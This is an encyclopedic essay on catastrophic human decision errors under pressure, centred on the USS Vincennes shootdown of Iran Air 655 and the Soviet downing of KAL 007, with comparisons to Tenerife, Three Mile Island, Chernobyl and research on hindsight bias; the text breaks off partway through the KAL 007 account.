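# Catastrophic and irreversible errors by human decision-makers under pressure

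## What is a catastrophic error under pressure, and how do we know what happened?

A catastrophic error under pressure is a mistaken decision, made in danger, haste or exhaustion, that contributes to large-scale death or destruction. The usual examples are pilots, military commanders and control-room operators, because they control powerful machinery under short deadlines. Accident investigators, engineers and psychologists have studied such errors closely since the Second World War. Five disasters stand out in that work: two shootdowns of airliners, a collision between two jumbo jets and two nuclear reactor accidents. They matter because they balance the cases in which a person's judgment averted disaster, as when a Soviet duty officer dismissed a false satellite warning of a missile attack in 1983.

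An irreversible decision is one whose main harm nobody can undo once it is carried out. Firing a missile at an aircraft is a clear example. Other acts become irreversible only with time. An operator who reduces a reactor's cooling water can increase it again, and the damage becomes permanent only if the fuel overheats first. The decision window is the time between noticing that a choice is needed and the last moment when anyone can still change it.

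The length of a decision window depends on when one starts counting. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's radar picked up the airliner about seven minutes before the captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key. Rogers himself learned of a possible threat later and had about 3 minutes 40 seconds. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings as head of U.S. Central Command, counted less than one minute, when the aircraft was closing to ten miles and Rogers could no longer put off the choice. The figure of 3 minutes 40 seconds fits the definition best, since it starts when the person deciding learned of the possible threat.

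It also helps to distinguish four kinds of pressure. A threat to life makes waiting feel dangerous. A short deadline limits how much anyone can check, whether or not anybody is in danger. Pressure to finish a job comes from schedules, costs and the wish not to waste what people have already done. The captain of the KLM jet at Tenerife was close to a legal limit on his crew's working hours. Fatigue reduces what a person can notice and work out, even in calm conditions. The accident at Three Mile Island began at four in the morning, and Chernobyl's reactor exploded at about 1:23 a.m. Several kinds can act at once. Crist thought the most reasonable explanation for one operator's false reports aboard the Vincennes was a combination of fatigue, combat, stress and tension. More time helps with only some kinds of pressure. Another ten minutes might have saved Iran Air 655, but the operators at Three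 Mile Island had nearly two hours and misread the plant's condition throughout.

### The five cases

| Disaster | Date and place | Who decided | The irreversible act | Decision window | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenerife runway collision | 27 March 1977, Los Rodeos airport, Canary Islands | Captain of a KLM Boeing 747 | Taking off without clearance while a Pan Am 747 was on the runway | About half a minute, from releasing the brakes to the speed that commits a crew to take off | 583 |
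| Three Mile Island | 28 March 1979, Pennsylvania | Control-room operators | Cutting back emergency cooling water | Nearly two hours, until the fuel began to overheat | None |
| Korean Air Lines 007 | 1 September 1983 (local date), near Sakhalin | Soviet air defence commanders | Ordering a fighter to fire on the airliner | At least 14 minutes, from the fighter pilot's report of visual contact | 269 |
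| Chernobyl | 26 April 1986, Soviet Ukraine | Reactor operators and the engineer supervising a test | Going ahead with the test on an unstable reactor | About 55 minutes, from an unplanned fall in power to the start of the test | About 30 within months; long-term toll disputed |
| Iran Air 655 | 3 July 1988, Strait of Hormuz | Captain of USS Vincennes | Firing two missiles | 3 minutes 40 seconds | 290 |

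The windows for Tenerife, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are less strictly defined than those for the shootdowns. Rogers knew he faced a choice he could not take back. The KLM captain apparently believed he had his clearance, and the two reactor crews did not think they were near a disaster. Their windows are the time in which they could have acted differently if they had seen a reason to.

The 14-minute figure for the Korean airliner comes from an opinion article, The Christian Science Monitor's *Revisiting Korean Airlines Flight 007*, and is a minimum, since Soviet radar had been following the aircraft for much longer. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives lists 246 passengers and 23 crew among the dead. The American inquiry's toll for Iran Air 655 is approximate. It used various sources to put "some 290 persons" aboard, because Iran had released neither a passenger manifest nor a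 list of the dead.

Two workers died within hours of the Chernobyl explosion, and another 28 people died of acute radiation sickness in the following months. Apart from a small number of deaths from thyroid cancer, the rest of the death toll is a projection. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, estimated up to about 4,000 eventual deaths among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. A year later Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues projected about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065, and campaign groups have published figures several times higher. Epidemiologists can't count the extra deaths directly, because more than 100,000 of those 600,000 people would die of cancer anyway and the increase is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. They instead multiply estimated doses by a risk per unit of dose,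 taken mostly from people who received more radiation, and the total depends heavily on whether they include millions of people who received very little.

### What investigators work from

Airliners carry one recorder for the voices in the cockpit and another for flight data such as heading, speed and altitude. Warships and air traffic centres keep radar and radio tapes, and power stations keep logs and computer printouts. Investigators try to fit these records and testimony to a single timeline, and the Vincennes inquiry is a good example of how much this can establish and of its limits.

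Analysts at a Navy laboratory in Virginia used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the airliner's track second by second and identify the buttons that individual operators pressed. The tapes showed the aircraft climbing steadily to 13,500 feet, where the first missile hit it. Several of the crew remembered something different. One operator testified that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet when it was ten miles away, and had been unable to forget the figure since. The ship's system recorded nearly 13,000 feet at that range. The gap was so wide that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain it.

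The tapes had limits too. Analysts could not extract the data from the large-display consoles where Rogers and his senior officers sat, so we have only those officers' word for what they called up on their screens. Fogarty's team also lacked the airliner's recorders and wreckage, which were Iran's to provide, and the American military was investigating one of its own warships. The evidence on the airliner's path is still hard to doubt, because it contradicts the crew's own account and another ship, USS Sides, independently saw the aircraft climbing.

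First official accounts usually rely on testimony, because that is what is available on the first day. Some ten hours after the shootdown, the Vincennes reported that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots, with a transponder code that marked it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The tapes did not leave the ship until two days later, after Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had briefed the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's statements with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was flying at more than 500 miles an hour (445 knots is about 512), diving, outside its usual air corridor and sending electronic signals from an F-14. Fogarty found that it was flying at between 400 and 475 miles an hour, climbing and inside the corridor, and found no evidence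 that it had sent F-14 signals. Each of these mistakes made the decision to fire look better. The account could have been wrong without anyone lying, because the people in the ship's combat centre had reported what they believed, and those mistaken beliefs were what the investigation was examining.

The Soviet account of the Korean airliner went wrong for a different reason. Soviet officials maintained that the aircraft was on a spying mission and had switched off its lights, though their own pilot had reported seeing the lights on. Investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil flying, later established that the Soviet Union had recovered information from both flight recorders in 1983. This information could have tested the official story, but the Soviet Union kept it secret. ICAO's first report, also published in 1983, could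 therefore only list hypotheses about why the aircraft had strayed.

The South China Morning Post's *KAL 007 real story* reports that officials working for Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, found a memo in early 1992 that led them to the recorders. Yeltsin released the secret military reports that October and, according to The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Hands KAL Data to South Korea, U.S*, expressed regret "that our country did not tell the truth about what happened". ICAO's council reopened the investigation on 18 December 1992, and Russian representatives handed over the original tapes three weeks later. Investigators also obtained an American transcript of the Soviet interceptor pilots' radio traffic. With the tapes, ICAO (1993) could support the first hypothesis on its old list, that the crew had strayed without knowing it, and found no sign that they ever knew a fighter was there. The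 families had waited almost ten years for this account. In 1992, international experts likewise revised their first account of Chernobyl, which had relied heavily on what Soviet delegates told them.

### Hindsight bias

A second difficulty is hindsight bias, which can affect the people who study an event even when they have good recordings. People who know an outcome tend to judge it more foreseeable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff's experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) made this bias a standard topic in psychology.

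Students read a passage of about 150 words on an obscure event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence presenting one of the endings as what had really happened. The sentence was false for three of those groups.

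Students who had not read an ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, compared with 57.2 per cent among those who had read that the British won. That difference is the largest in the study, so it is larger than the typical effect. Over six versions of the experiment Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in all 24 students gave a higher probability to the ending they believed was true. The increase ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 points and averaged 10.8. Students also judged the relevance of the evidence differently. The statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.78 on a seven-point scale of relevance among students who thought the British had won and 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had.

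A second experiment is more directly relevant to inquiries. Fischhoff told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The average shift was still 9.2 points, not significantly smaller than before. When another group guessed how students who did not know the ending would answer, the average shift was 8.7 points.

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which is moderate by the standards of psychology. Attempts to reduce the bias did not make it smaller. Direct repeats of Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found a clear effect of 0.60 with 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference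 among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled every comparison. A catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists two failures and one success, but the second failure closely matches the Brazilian study in subject and wording and may well use the same data. The bias is probably real, but its size in any one setting is uncertain, and none of these experiments asked students to judge a captain after 290 deaths.

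For accident inquiries, the shift in relevance may matter more than the shift in probability. One officer aboard the Vincennes suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. A reader who knows how the day ended will focus on that remark, but Rogers heard it among many others, most of which pointed the other way. Fogarty's team tried to allow for this by first setting out the intelligence and background the ship had before the engagement. Fischhoff's second experiment gives some reason to doubt that this is enough.

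Allowing for hindsight can also become an excuse. Crowe, endorsing the report, wrote that given what was in Rogers's mind "there was no other prudent or responsible course". Yet Fogarty's team thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his ship's own combat system. That judgment depends much less on knowing the outcome, since consoles in the room showed the correct altitude at the time. A fair test of any of these decisions is whether contrary information was available, and what the decision-maker would have had to give up to check it.

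### The selection problem

Inquiries study disasters, but when someone decides well under the same pressure, usually nothing happens and nobody investigates. The Vincennes file has a rare record of some cases that did not end in disaster. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft or other contacts, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. Each time, a crew had to decide what it was looking at, but the inquiry records little more than the totals. One episode is better documented because Dubai's air traffic controllers formally protested. On 8 June USS Halyburton ordered a British Airways flight to turn, which brought it close to another airliner.

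Such numbers don't give a reliable error rate, because the result depends on what the shootdown is measured against. One wrongful shootdown against about 150 challenges is a rate below one per cent, but against the challenges to airliners alone it is one in three. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman control centre in a single week that July, and measured against a month of that traffic the rate is one in several thousand. A more useful rate would be how often a commander who is already in a fight makes the wrong decision about an unidentified aircraft that is approaching, but nobody recorded this.

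The captain of USS Sides, about 18 miles away, watched the same aircraft at the same time and judged it no threat. The comparison is imperfect, because he was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for his ship. His judgment was also recorded only because another captain nearby misjudged the aircraft. Celebrated rescues are similarly flawed as evidence, because people remember the officer who was right to wait and seldom hear of the many who waited when nothing was at stake.

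## Why did USS Vincennes shoot down a climbing airliner?

USS Vincennes was one of the US Navy's most advanced cruisers. Its Aegis system, which links a long-range radar to computers and missiles, tracked Iran Air 655 accurately from the runway until the missiles hit, but the people using it came to believe that the aircraft was a fighter diving towards them. Fogarty's team set out the events minute by minute in findings published by the Department of Defense. Times here are Iranian local time, and distances are in nautical miles.

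### The gunboat fight

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. In April, American and Iranian forces had fought a one-day battle in the same waters, during which Iranian fighters took off from Bandar Abbas. After Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, revised orders stressed that captains could fire before an attacker did. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian operation around the weekend of 4 July. On 25 June, Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners and military aircraft share. Iran's F-14s had been delivered without anti-ship weapons, but American commanders thought Iran might be adapting them to attack ships.

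At about 07:00 on 3 July the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw armed speedboats of Iran's Revolutionary Guards near a Pakistani merchant ship. The Vincennes sent its helicopter to watch them. At 09:45 the helicopter's crew saw puffs of smoke about 100 yards away and reported that one group of boats had fired at them. Rogers took both ships towards the boats at high speed. At 10:09 he asked for permission to fire. He received it at 10:11 and opened fire at 10:13. The gunfight lasted 20 minutes, and the airliner's whole flight took place during it.

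### Seven minutes in the air

Flight 655 took off at 10:17, 27 minutes late, and the Vincennes picked it up at once, 47 miles away. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every aircraft coming out of Iran. The identification supervisor looked for it in the commercial flight timetable but did not find it. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history written for the US Navy, attributes this to the dark room, a time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the late departure.

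The crew began radio warnings at 10:19 and got no reply. At 10:20 the identification supervisor announced a military transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Several others thought they had heard the ship's intelligence room report an F-14, though the man on duty there denied it. An operator then added an "F-14" tag to the aircraft's symbol on the large screens. Rogers learned of the possible threat at about this point, which left him 3 minutes 40 seconds to decide.

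One of the ship's two main guns jammed in the same minute. To aim the other, the officer directing the surface fight put the ship into a hard turn at 30 knots, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat centre. At 10:21 the Vincennes told headquarters in Bahrain that it would fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away unless the aircraft turned back. Headquarters agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. An officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard.

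At 10:22 the aircraft passed the 20-mile mark at about 10,000 feet. Rogers held his fire because his crew had detected no radar signals from it. He had the crew prepare to point a missile-guidance radar at it, which usually made Iranian military pilots turn back.

When the airliner was just inside 15 miles, the spoken reports of its altitude became wrong. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped track nearby aircraft, called out on the internal voice circuit that it was descending and speeding up. The officer beside Rogers, his main adviser on air threats, passed this on. Crowe estimated that Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Rogers believed that his missiles became less likely to hit inside ten miles. He turned the firing key at 10:24:05, the missiles left 17 seconds later, and the first one hit the airliner at 10:24:43.

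### What Rogers was told and what the ship recorded

| What Rogers heard or knew | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| The aircraft came from a military airfield | True, but ten civilian flights were also due to leave Bandar Abbas that day |
| It was flying straight at the ship | True, because the ship was a mile from the centre of the air route to Dubai |
| It did not answer warnings | True, but the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequencies |
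| It was giving off no radar signals | The ships detected none, but a climbing airliner's weather radar points above them |
| It was off the centre of the air route | True by about 3.4 miles, but the route was 20 miles wide |
| It was speeding up | It went from about 350 knots at 10:21 to 385 at launch, during a normal climb |
| It veered towards the Montgomery | Its recorded course stayed between 202 and 211 degrees throughout |
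| It was sending a code used by F-14s | The combat system recorded only its assigned code, which was of a type that airliners use |
| It was descending | It climbed without a break to 13,500 feet |

The accurate evidence fitted an airliner at least as well as an attacker. For example, the aircraft didn't answer any of the ship's nine warnings. The ship sent five of them on the military distress frequency, although the briefing for ships entering the Gulf had said that on that frequency "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". It sent the other four on the civilian distress frequency, but Fogarty's team thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and two sets of air traffic controllers to monitor it.

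The warnings also gave a course, speed and position without making clear which aircraft they were for. *Vincennes Case Study*, published by the U.S. Naval Institute in 1993, reports that the Navy later judged there was only one warning a pilot could have been sure was meant for him. USS Sides sent it about 40 seconds before the launch.

The two signs that pointed most clearly to an attack were the military code and the descent, and both were wrong.

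### Where the F-14 came from

An IFF system sends a radio query, and an aircraft's transponder answers in one or more modes. Military aircraft use Mode II, while airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III. The airliner answered in Mode III with the code 6760 for its whole flight, but the identification supervisor reported Mode II with the code 1100.

He had read this on a separate control unit with a range gate, a setting that accepts replies only from a chosen distance. When he selected the airliner as it took off, the gate settled around Bandar Abbas. It did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds. A reply from any military aircraft parked at the airfield would then have appeared on his unit as though the airliner had sent it. Signals from the ground would not normally reach the ship, but that morning layers of air near the sea surface were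 trapping radio waves and carrying them much farther than usual.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. The unit picked up the military code only once, and Crist accepted that nobody could verify its source. Fogarty's team also mentioned an Iranian C-130 transport that was sending the code 11 in Mode I, which is easy to confuse with 1100 in Mode II. That aircraft took off only as Vincennes launched its missiles, so it could have caused the first report only if its transponder was on while it was parked.

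The crew could also have caught the mistake. The main combat system matched each code to a particular aircraft, and it never linked a Mode II code to this one. After the F-14 report, the tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply. He did not change his mind, and the reply did not rule out a military aircraft, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III too.

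### Why the crew reported a descent

Fogarty's team could not fully explain the altitude reports. The Navy medical experts Fogarty consulted thought that stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. Task fixation is attending to one task so narrowly that contrary signals go unnoticed. It fits Rogers fairly well, because his screen stayed on the gunboats and he relied on spoken reports about the aircraft.

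Experts described what happened to the tactical information coordinator as scenario fulfilment, which means interpreting new information to fit the situation one already expects. He was convinced the aircraft was an F-14 coming to attack, and an attacker would be likely to descend. He testified that he used every pause on the communications circuit to remind the senior officers of the aircraft, in case the gunboats distracted them. Towards the end he was shouting. He also thought the air-warfare coordinator, who was in charge of his team, was inexperienced and weak, so he took the lead himself.

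The tapes contain some evidence of strain that does not depend on memory. In the last two minutes, one operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a missile-guidance radar, but the requests failed because the air-warfare coordinator had not completed the authorisation. The coordinator pressed the wrong button five times while the computer was prompting him to select a weapon, and found the right one three seconds after Rogers turned the key.

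The main objection to the stress explanation is that too many people reported the same thing. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) repeats a passage that Rogers attributed to the medical team's own draft report, which called it "highly implausible" that five or more operators, most of them experienced with the equipment, would misread their displays in the same way. Roberts, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, also objected that a tentative suggestion had become a firm claim. Relying on the report and its endorsements, five psychologists told Congress that stress had clearly contributed, and Congress then funded research on decisions under stress.

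The objection is weaker if most of the five heard about a descent without seeing one. Crowe noted that three others had supported the tactical information coordinator's account, but perhaps not independently. One man testified that the aircraft had dropped by 5,000 to 6,000 feet, although his console did not display altitude. Everyone was on the same circuit, so one person's mistaken report could have convinced the rest.

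The speaker may have made a simple mistake. Fogarty's team suggested that the tactical information coordinator gave only the range, which others took for altitude, or that he mixed up the two numbers on his display. He remembered reporting at each mile from 11 miles inwards, when the aircraft was at around 12,000 feet. A listener who heard "eleven, ten, nine" could easily have mistaken this for a falling altitude in thousands of feet. Nobody can check, because the ship did not record its internal voice circuits.

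Memory may have added another error. Several of the crew remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which is close to the airliner's altitude about half a minute after the missiles hit, as the wreckage fell. Some of them may have read the altitude correctly then and later remembered seeing it before the launch.

### The track-number mix-up

Rogers offered a different explanation. Ships in the Gulf shared their radar pictures over a data link, where each aircraft had a four-digit track number. The Vincennes first called the airliner 4474, while USS Sides called it 4131. At 10:18 the Vincennes's computer matched the two tracks as one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474, without alerting anyone to the change. The destroyer USS Spruance then happened to give 4474 to an American A-6 attack jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. A British warship, HMS Manchester, joined the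 link and brought that track into the Vincennes's system.

Rogers remembered asking "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was about 20 miles away. Anyone who entered that old track number would have seen data for a fast, descending jet.

Dotterway's master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), which Roberts supervised, tested this idea by comparing 18 altitudes that the crew remembered with the recorded data. The recorded altitudes rose almost perfectly in step with time (correlation 0.98), while the remembered ones tended to fall, though much less consistently (correlation −0.49). The gap between the two grew as the launch approached and reached as much as 7,000 feet.

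The best evidence for the mix-up is a five-second entry on the tapes. At 10:22 an operator selected track 4474, which was then 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots for the supposed F-14. The airliner's recorded speed never exceeded 385.

However, track 4474 dropped out of the system 40 seconds after that entry, before the last reports of a descent, and the ranges in those reports were the airliner's, not the distant jet's. The mix-up may therefore explain why some of the crew began talking of a descent at 20 to 25 miles, as they remembered doing, but not why the reports continued. The evidence that Rogers asked about 4474 is his own recollection, and Dotterway relied on interviews with him.

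Fogarty's team wrote that no confusion of tracks had occurred because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this does not address the reuse of 4474. Roberts and Dotterway (1995), in *The vincennes incident*, still described the mix-up as one possible explanation. Cox presents it as fact, writing that the crew gave Rogers a true report about the wrong aircraft. This goes further than the evidence, which supports the mix-up as a contributing cause.

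### Displays and the chain of trust

Poor displays made each of these errors easier. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to compare successive altitude readings on a small console display. The IFF range gate did not move with the aircraft, and the computer changed a track number without alerting the crew. Fogarty and Crowe both said that Aegis had worked as designed, but Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large screens and making the range gate follow the selected aircraft, and Crowe wanted vital data separated from the rest.

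For the Gulf, Rogers had also put one of his best air-defence officers beside him as his adviser and had him talk to headquarters by radio. A less experienced officer took over as air-warfare coordinator and became little more than a console operator. Crist thought this had removed a second check on the information.

The adviser could have checked the reports himself, since a console directly in front of him showed the aircraft climbing, but he did not look at it. He said he had worked with the men making the reports and had "no reason to doubt them". Captain Rogers trusted the adviser in the same way, so his belief that the aircraft was a diving F-14 rested largely on the word of one or two petty officers.

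### Did the errors change the outcome?

In his endorsement, Crowe listed the problems that Rogers could neither control nor dismiss, including the gunfight, the airfield, the aircraft's course, the unanswered warnings and the shortage of time. He argued that even without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have been "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it as a threat. An attacker could fly along an air route or send a civilian code, and could still attack from 13,000 feet. The crew had made mistakes, but in Crowe's view nobody was culpable.

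The other American reviewers did not entirely agree. Crist supported Rogers's decision given the information Rogers had, but thought the final report that the aircraft was descending rapidly "may have been pivotal". Fogarty's team called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft in the Gulf was not hostile.

Crowe's argument is also too broad. If an attacker might use an air route, a civilian code and a normal climb, then the airliner could have done hardly anything to clear itself except answer or turn. The "assumed enemy" label did not by itself permit anyone to fire. The rules required a positive identification unless an aircraft showed hostile intent, and a reported dive at the ship was strong evidence of hostile intent. Rogers had already let the aircraft pass 20 miles because one sign did not fit an attack. A correct altitude would quite possibly have made him wait again.

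Other critics asked why the Vincennes was in a gunfight at all. The U.S. Naval Institute's article draws heavily on Commander David Carlson, the captain of USS Sides. It says that on 2 June Rogers brought the Vincennes close to an Iranian frigate that was lawfully searching a merchant ship. Carlson's predecessor protested that this would inflame matters, and headquarters ordered the Vincennes to back off. The men of the Sides began calling the Vincennes "Robocruiser".

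According to Cox, Rogers had moved 50 miles from his station towards the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July before a superior countermanded the move. The helicopter's pilot admitted to investigators that he had flown closer to the boats than his orders allowed. The Vincennes then crossed into Iranian waters at about 10:10 without the knowledge of Less, the admiral who approved opening fire. Crowe testified in 1992 that the boats had turned towards the ship at 10:12, a minute after Rogers received permission to shoot at them. The public version of Fogarty's report left out the crossing, and Crowe had at first told the press that the ship was in international waters.

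In partial defense of Rogers, Fogarty's team accepted that the boats had fired first, at the helicopter, and that Rogers had followed the rules of engagement. Those rules allowed a ship to pursue attackers into Iranian waters if they remained an imminent threat, but critics dispute whether these boats did. Rogers's aggressiveness helps explain why he was fighting beneath an air route with little attention to spare. It does not explain the false altitude reports, and a captain eager to shoot would probably not have waited while the aircraft closed from 20 miles to about 11.

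The Navy followed Fogarty's recommendation and disciplined nobody, and Rogers received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour. Crowe put the main blame on Iran for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. Iran maintains that the shootdown was a deliberate act and a war crime. It sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. In a 1996 settlement, the American government agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

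The American evidence supports much of Iran's account. It shows that the airliner was climbing in its assigned corridor and sending the right code, and that the warship was in Iranian waters. It does not support the charge that the crew knew they were firing at an airliner. Before the launch, the crew told headquarters that they were facing an F-14, and 25 minutes after it they were still reporting that they had shot one down.

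### Why USS Sides did not speak up

Carlson was watching almost the same data over the link, and the Vincennes had told his ship that the aircraft was an F-14. He read its altitude and speed from a console and asked whether it was emitting radar signals. He also had his crew point a missile-guidance radar at it. Iranian military pilots usually turned back when this happened, but the aircraft kept coming. Airliners do not normally carry equipment to detect such a radar.

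Carlson concluded that the aircraft was no threat because it was climbing and fairly slow, it emitted no radar signals, and no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. By his own account, he still thought it might be an F-14, though not a dangerous one, although Cox writes that he judged it to be a civilian airliner.

At about 10:21, two of Carlson's crew worked out from the transponder code that the aircraft was probably a commercial flight. They remembered telling the officer between them and Carlson in the chain of command, but that officer did not remember hearing it. Carlson said he learned of their conclusion only after the Vincennes had fired.

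Carlson was astonished when he overheard Rogers announce that he would shoot. He reviewed the evidence again, then began to doubt himself because Rogers had an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team on board. "He must know something I don't know," he remembered thinking. The Vincennes had also just taken tactical command of Carlson's ship. Carlson later accepted some responsibility, saying he should have pushed for a second look at the aircraft. The Vincennes did have the better radar, but the belief that the aircraft was a diving F-14 came from its crew's spoken reports, which the ship's radar data contradicted.

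## Why did Soviet air defence destroy Korean Air Lines flight 007?

The Soviet officers who ordered the attack on Korean Air Lines flight 007 had far more time than Captain Rogers, and nobody was shooting at them. Their radar was tracking the Boeing 747 near Kamchatka by 16:23 on 31 August 1983 (all times are GMT), and a fighter fired on it near Sakhalin island two hours later, shortly before dawn there. The fullest account is ICAO's 1993 report, which includes transcripts of the tapes from the Soviet command centres. A British government file, *Hong Kong compensation claim regarding Korean Air Lines* (1993), contains a copy of the transcripts.

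### The airliner's error

Flight 007 left Anchorage for Seoul at 13:00. Its autopilot could either hold a compass heading set by the crew (heading mode) or follow programmed waypoints (navigation mode) using an inertial navigation system (INS), which works out an aircraft's position from its own movements. Three minutes after take-off the aircraft reached a magnetic heading of about 245 degrees, which it held until the missiles hit it more than five hours later.

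ICAO could not determine whether the crew never switched the autopilot to navigation mode or switched too late, when the aircraft was already more than 7.5 nautical miles from its programmed route. Beyond that distance, the INS could not take over, and the autopilot kept its old heading even with the switch in the right position. The panels that display the autopilot's mode had no indication for heading mode.

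The crew could still have noticed that they were off course. After 49 minutes they passed 12 nautical miles north of the radio beacon at Bethel, in western Alaska, where the airline's procedures required them to check their position. The inertial navigation system should have been accurate to within two nautical miles at that point. The system later signalled each waypoint at roughly the expected time, because it did so even when the aircraft was passing far to one side. At 18:05 the crew compared winds by radio with another Korean Air Lines flight, which they thought was a few minutes behind on the same route. The other aircraft had a 35-knot tailwind, while theirs had a 15-knot headwind. Both crews found the difference odd, but neither asked what caused it.

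Other crews had made similar mistakes. In almost 12 per cent of the 101 reports of INS navigation errors that ICAO examined, crews had strayed significantly because they did not notice that the autopilot was in heading mode. One crew was 250 nautical miles off its route in May 1983, and blamed complacency, boredom and fatigue. Flight 007's crew showed no sign of pressure. Their voice recorder picked up yawns and a conversation about where to change dollars in Seoul.

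### From unidentified to military

An American RC-135, a four-engined reconnaissance aircraft, was circling off Kamchatka that night ahead of an expected Soviet missile test. The airliner passed south of it at about 16:00. Soviet air defence assumed that the airliner was another RC-135, because its behaviour and the pattern of radio traffic resembled earlier intrusions. ICAO attributed the confusion to the two aircraft's proximity. But Oberg, an American engineer who studied Soviet aerospace accidents, writes in *KAL 007* (1993) that they were never closer than 150 kilometres and that radar crews did not mix up their tracks. In his account, operators first took the airliner for a tanker and then for a second RC-135 that was testing the coastal defences.

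At 16:37 the radars lost the airliner. The plotting team filled the gap with a forecast track that curved south, because earlier intruders had done so. At 16:41 controllers sent two fighters east to meet an aircraft that was still flying south-west. The radars found it again five minutes later and the fighters turned to chase it, but they could not catch up and had to return to base. This is a clear case of scenario fulfilment, and it helped cause the failure that the Sakhalin commanders inherited.

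Plotters on Kamchatka had marked the track as one unidentified aircraft, but those on Sakhalin marked it as one military aircraft, although no Soviet pilot had yet seen it. At 17:27 the commanding general in the Sakhalin area heard that an RC-135 was on its way, though this identification was still provisional. At 17:52 the target's steady course raised doubts, and someone asked whether it might be Soviet. One minute later ground control received an order to treat it as a combat target and destroy it if it violated the border.

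That order set a condition on the aircraft's location but did not require anyone to identify it. It came 32 minutes before the launch, while evidence was still coming in, so it was a case of premature closure, though it could still be reversed.

At 17:58 General Kornukov, who commanded the Sokol air base on Sakhalin, passed on the task to Lieutenant Colonel Gerasimenko, the acting commander of the fighter regiment. Major Gennadi Osipovich was to follow the target and identify it, while staying at a distance that allowed an immediate strike. These instructions conflicted, because a pilot identifies an aircraft at night by drawing close beside it but attacks from several kilometres behind. Controllers also had orders not to bring fighters up directly astern, because they expected a cannon in the target's tail. The belief that the aircraft was military thus kept Osipovich away from the position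 where he could have found out that it wasn't.

When Osipovich reported at 18:08 that he could see the target, Kornukov asked how many jet trails it had and said, "If there are four jet trails, then it's an RC-135." A Boeing 747 also has four engines, so this test could not distinguish the two. At 18:09 a controller received an order to destroy the target. The commanders immediately told him to wait until it crossed the border, because some of them worried about firing over the high seas. They could therefore still hold back when an objection seemed important enough.

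### The question of the lights

ACIG's *The 007-Kill* (2003), an article by a group of aviation historians, reproduces intercepted radio traffic in which Osipovich reported the target's flashing anti-collision lights early, at about 18:11. At around the same time, his controller told him the target was military, then asked whether he could determine its type. Osipovich answered that it was unclear.

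The airliner entered Soviet airspace again at about 18:16. At 18:17 an officer of the air defence command said that it might be a passenger aircraft. The officers were by then confused about whether it was showing lights, and someone confirmed the order to destroy it, saying, "If there are no lights it cannot be a passenger". Kornukov then told Gerasimenko to ask the pilot. At 18:18 the controller relayed the reply that the navigation light and the flashing light were both on.

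The lights did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner, but the report of them removed the only reason anyone had just given for ruling one out. The report seems to have had some effect. At 18:19 ground control told Osipovich to flash his own lights and force the intruder to land at Sokol, and a minute later to fire a warning burst. But when Kornukov ordered the warning, he also ordered a second fighter brought in for the attack. By 18:22 the order was again to destroy the target, although nobody had settled the officer's question.

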